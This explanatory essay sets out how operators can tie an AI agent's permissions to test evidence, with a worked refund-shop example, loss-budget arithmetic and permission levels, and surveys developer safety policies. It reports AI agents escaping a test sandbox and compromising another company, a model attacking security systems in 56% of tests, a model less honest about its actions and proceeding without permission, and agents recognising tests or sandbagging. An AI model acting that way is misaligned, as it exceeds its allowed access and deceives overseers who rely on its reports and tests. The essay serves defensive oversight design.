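The proof for a worst-case shield does not depend on the agent's abilities, but other evidence does, including behaviour tests, fallback drills and any assumption that the agent cannot break through the write boundary.

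### What an approval should cover

An approval for the shop's agent might look like this:

```
Agent:        Version 14, with the listed model, instructions and memory
Tools:        Order lookup; refunds of up to 500 dollars
Task length:  Up to 20 steps
Speed:        Up to 10 actions a minute
Scale:        One copy, 200 refunds a day
Skill:        No failures in 300 refund trials
              No success in 50 attempts to break out of its sandbox
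Expires:      After 90 days
```

Software outside the agent can enforce the limits on tools, task length, speed and scale, for instance by stopping a task after 20 steps. Operators have to measure the agent's skill again because the software cannot limit it.

The approval lapses under one skill entry if the agent gets worse at refunds, and under the other if it gets better at escaping from its *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which it runs. An upgrade that improves both abilities therefore invalidates part of the approval, although the shop's staff will only notice that the agent does its job better.

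OpenAI concluded from the failures of its long-running model that tests should match the mix of tasks and the length of runs in deployment.

### From trials to a daily limit

Suppose that the shop accepts an average loss of 1,000 dollars a day from bad refunds, and that one bad refund costs at most 500 dollars. The permitted number of refunds is

refunds per day = daily loss budget / (failure rate × cost of one failure)

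After 300 trials without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. If each failure loses at most 500 dollars, the average loss per refund is at most about 0.01 × 500 = 5 dollars. The agent may then pay 200 refunds a day, which keeps the average daily loss to about 1,000 dollars or less.

The operators now let the agent handle orders from companies as well, and only 30 of the 300 trials resemble such orders. For these, the failure rate could be as high as 10% and the average loss 50 dollars, so the agent may pay only 20 of these refunds a day. (If it also kept its old allowance for private customers, the two kinds of refund would have to share the budget. The example assumes that the operators apply the lower limit to all refunds.)

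| Relevant trials | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Average loss per refund, in dollars | Refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 5 | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 8 | 125 |
| 30 | 0 | 10% | 50 | 20 |
| 30 | 1 | 15% | 75 | 13 |

The budget limits the average loss, not the loss on any particular day. If the failure rate is 1% and failures are independent, three or more of the 200 refunds will go wrong on about 32% of days, and the shop can then lose more than 1,000 dollars. To keep such days below 5%, the operators would have to lower the limit to 82 refunds a day.

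The calculation also assumes that real orders resemble the trials. If a fraudster discovers a story that always works, all 200 refunds could go wrong in one day, costing $100,000. With a limit of 20 refunds a day, the loss would be $10,000.

To return to 200 refunds a day, the agent needs another 270 trials without a failure. These take nine hours in a simulator at two minutes each, or two weeks with real orders at 20 a day. If the shop can take two weeks to discover a bad refund, it can't count the last refunds as successes until four weeks after the change.

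### Permission levels

Operators can calculate a new limit after each change, but it is easier to define a few levels in advance. The following scheme for the shop is an illustration, and each level also requires the evidence for the levels below it:

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required | Retest after | Evidence expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the fallback answers urgent requests | A successful fallback drill | A change to the fallback or the services it must keep running | 90 days |
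| 1 | Draft refunds for a person to send | A check that the agent has no other way to pay | A new tool or permission | 90 days |
| 2 | Pay refunds that a person reviews while the bank can still cancel them | A drill with the largest permitted number of open refunds | More speed, more copies or a shorter cancellation period | 90 days |
| 3 | Pay 20 refunds a day without review | 30 relevant trials without a failure | New weights, instructions, memory, tools or types of customer, or longer tasks | 30 days |
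| 4 | Pay 200 refunds a day without review | 300 relevant trials without a failure, and four weeks at level 3 | The same changes as for level 3 | 90 days |

The expiry dates guard against changes that nobody recorded. For example, customers may have learned which complaints produce a refund, even though the agent and its tools have not changed.

When evidence lapses, software outside the agent should immediately lower the agent's permissions to the highest level that the remaining evidence supports, without waiting for a person. If refunds are still open, the fallback has to finish or cancel them. The agent should move up only one level at a time, after a person has reviewed the new evidence.

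The rule is uneven because an agent that spends a day at too low a level delays some refunds, while one that spends a day at too high a level may lose money that the shop cannot recover. Frequent false alarms are still a problem, because operators may be tempted to switch off the automatic rule. They should therefore record how often a drop turns out to be unnecessary.

Other proposals contain parts of this scheme. Britto would let an agent regain lost permissions once the evidence for them is restored. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by slowing down an agent's tool calls, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent shutdown. The Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability.

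That recommendation should be restricted so that only trials resembling what the next level permits count towards promotion. Otherwise, an agent could earn permission to issue 500-dollar refunds by correctly issuing many 5-dollar ones, even though reliability with small refunds is weak evidence of reliability with large ones.

### How developers decide when to test again

AI companies mostly apply this logic to whole models. In the basic form described in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer must delay a model that has a certain capability unless certain protections are in place. This only works if the developer tests often enough to notice the capability. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies typically plan to test during training and both before and after deployment.

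Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to repeat its capability tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. It also required tests every three months, to detect gains from fine-tuning and better tools. A 2024 revision extended the three-month interval to six months, and Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

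Both early triggers suit a company that releases a few models a year, but an agent that changes itself 40 times a day can make 3,600 changes in three months while using little computation. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also found no rigorous justification for the numerical thresholds in the first version of the policy, and called for accountability when a developer wrongly classifies a dangerous model as safe.

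OpenAI also reviews its safety reports both after certain events and on a schedule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, the company also considers at least every six months whether an update is necessary. The trigger for new integrations is especially relevant to agents because it applies when an agent's tools change but its model doesn't.

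#### Access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" capability threshold, and also during development for a model at the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra as the first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

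OpenAI planned a general release of the model but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Defenders would get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI would watch how the model performed among them before expanding access.

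This is a clear example of moving up slowly. But the levels depend mainly on who is using the model, whereas the shop's levels depend on how much evidence there is about the agent. A trusted user whose agent has just rewritten its memory would still need levels based on evidence about the agent.

#### Safety cases for training

Training can change an agent more than anything that happens after release. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It started the large run on August 28, after adding new safety requirements.

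A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any such run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each capability level makes them hard to build as rigorously as in aviation.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the business journalist 卜, describes the proposed procedure. A second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. A run also pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time.

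This is close to the rule that permissions drop as soon as evidence lapses. However, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before its public release. At each stage, the company assesses whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

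A case from September shows why approval for one model should not carry over to its successor. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission.

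#### Runtime assurance in the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus addresses agents that change after approval more directly. Its principle of runtime assurance requires an agent's accumulated state and actions to keep satisfying the properties its developers validated. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers check new information before it enters long-term memory and save checkpoints they can return to. Organisations that use the agent should decide in advance when to intervene. Monitoring has to run independently of the agent, so that nobody relies on the agent's own reports.

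The principle addresses the right question but does not specify how much evidence a given permission needs, which the loss budget does. Bengio and colleagues also leave self-improving agents as an open problem, calling them a "moving target". Operators could limit how much such an agent changes between tests, for example by letting it edit its notes but not its tools.

### When tests give the wrong picture

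Capability-indexed assurance depends on tests of what the agent can do, and there are good reasons to doubt those tests. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a large model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand. Some weaknesses appear only under conditions that resemble deployment. An approval cannot list an unknown ability, but its limits on tools, steps and copies still restrict how the agent can use one. Operators should also retest the agent when it succeeds unexpectedly. If it solves a problem by a route they thought was closed, its skill is outside the tested range even though the result is good.

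Developers can then use failures in deployment to improve the tests. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents it had observed with the long-running model, and reports that progress on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

#### A perfect score

Tests can also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

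A perfect test score does not show the limit of an agent's skill, so it cannot support a claim that the agent is unable to do harder tasks. If an approval depends on such a claim, operators should look for a harder test well before the score reaches 100%, for instance when it passes 50%. Until they have one, they should assume the agent can do the harder tasks.

#### An agent that recognises the test

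An agent may behave well because it has noticed that it is in a test. Suppose it recognises 80% of the refund trials and always behaves well in those. Then only 60 of the 300 trials show how it behaves in real work. The failure rate could be as high as 5%, so the limit falls from 200 refunds a day to 40. In its training guidelines, OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking a run if the rate exceeds a set threshold.

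This correction does not work for tests of dangerous skills, because an agent can deliberately do badly on them (sandbagging). No number of trials will then reveal what it can do. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the test as a trap would also have made no attempts. Real work under tight limits provides better evidence, especially if people inspect a random sample of it.

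#### The same model with better software

An agent's capabilities can grow without any change to its weights. Its *scaffolding*, the software that surrounds the model, may give it more time to reason, better tools or more attempts. The sandbox entry in the shop's approval illustrates the effect. After 50 failed attempts, the chance of success per attempt could still be 6%. If new scaffolding allows the agent to try 20 times, and the attempts are independent, its chance of escaping at least once could be

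1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

Some measures don't detect such gains. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed common capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

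Approval should therefore cover the model and its scaffolding together. Testers should also give the model at least as many attempts, as many tools and as much time as it could have in use. OpenAI's published results for Astra on the V8 flaws, for instance, are for the model with Daybreak Blue access, which is less restricted than the default version.

### When to limit effects instead of measuring skill

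All these problems matter less if the agent cannot do much damage, however capable it is. If the payment service limits the agent to 1,000 dollars of unreviewed refunds a day, the shop cannot lose more than that on them, even if every one goes wrong. The operators don't need to estimate the failure rate, and the limit still holds after the agent rewrites its instructions. The limit has to apply to the shop's account rather than to each agent, because ten copies with separate limits could lose 10,000 dollars a day.

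This protection also restricts agents that test well. If the average refund is 50 dollars, the agent can pay only 20 refunds a day after 300 successful trials. The limit based on trials would allow 200 refunds, worth 10,000 dollars in total. Testing can therefore give the agent more freedom, but the shop has to accept the risk that the tests were misleading.

A limit on effects is better when one failure could cause an unacceptable loss, when the agent changes faster than operators can test it, or when they suspect that it recognises their tests. But operators can limit only effects that software can count, such as payments, deleted files and network connections. The harm from bad medical advice or a subtle error in a program depends on what the text means, so operators have to rely on tests and human review to prevent it.

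Limits on an agent's effects also depend partly on its skill, because a sufficiently capable agent may break them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape from the sandbox. The practical rule for a maintainer is to test the barrier against the most capable version of the agent before that version runs behind it.
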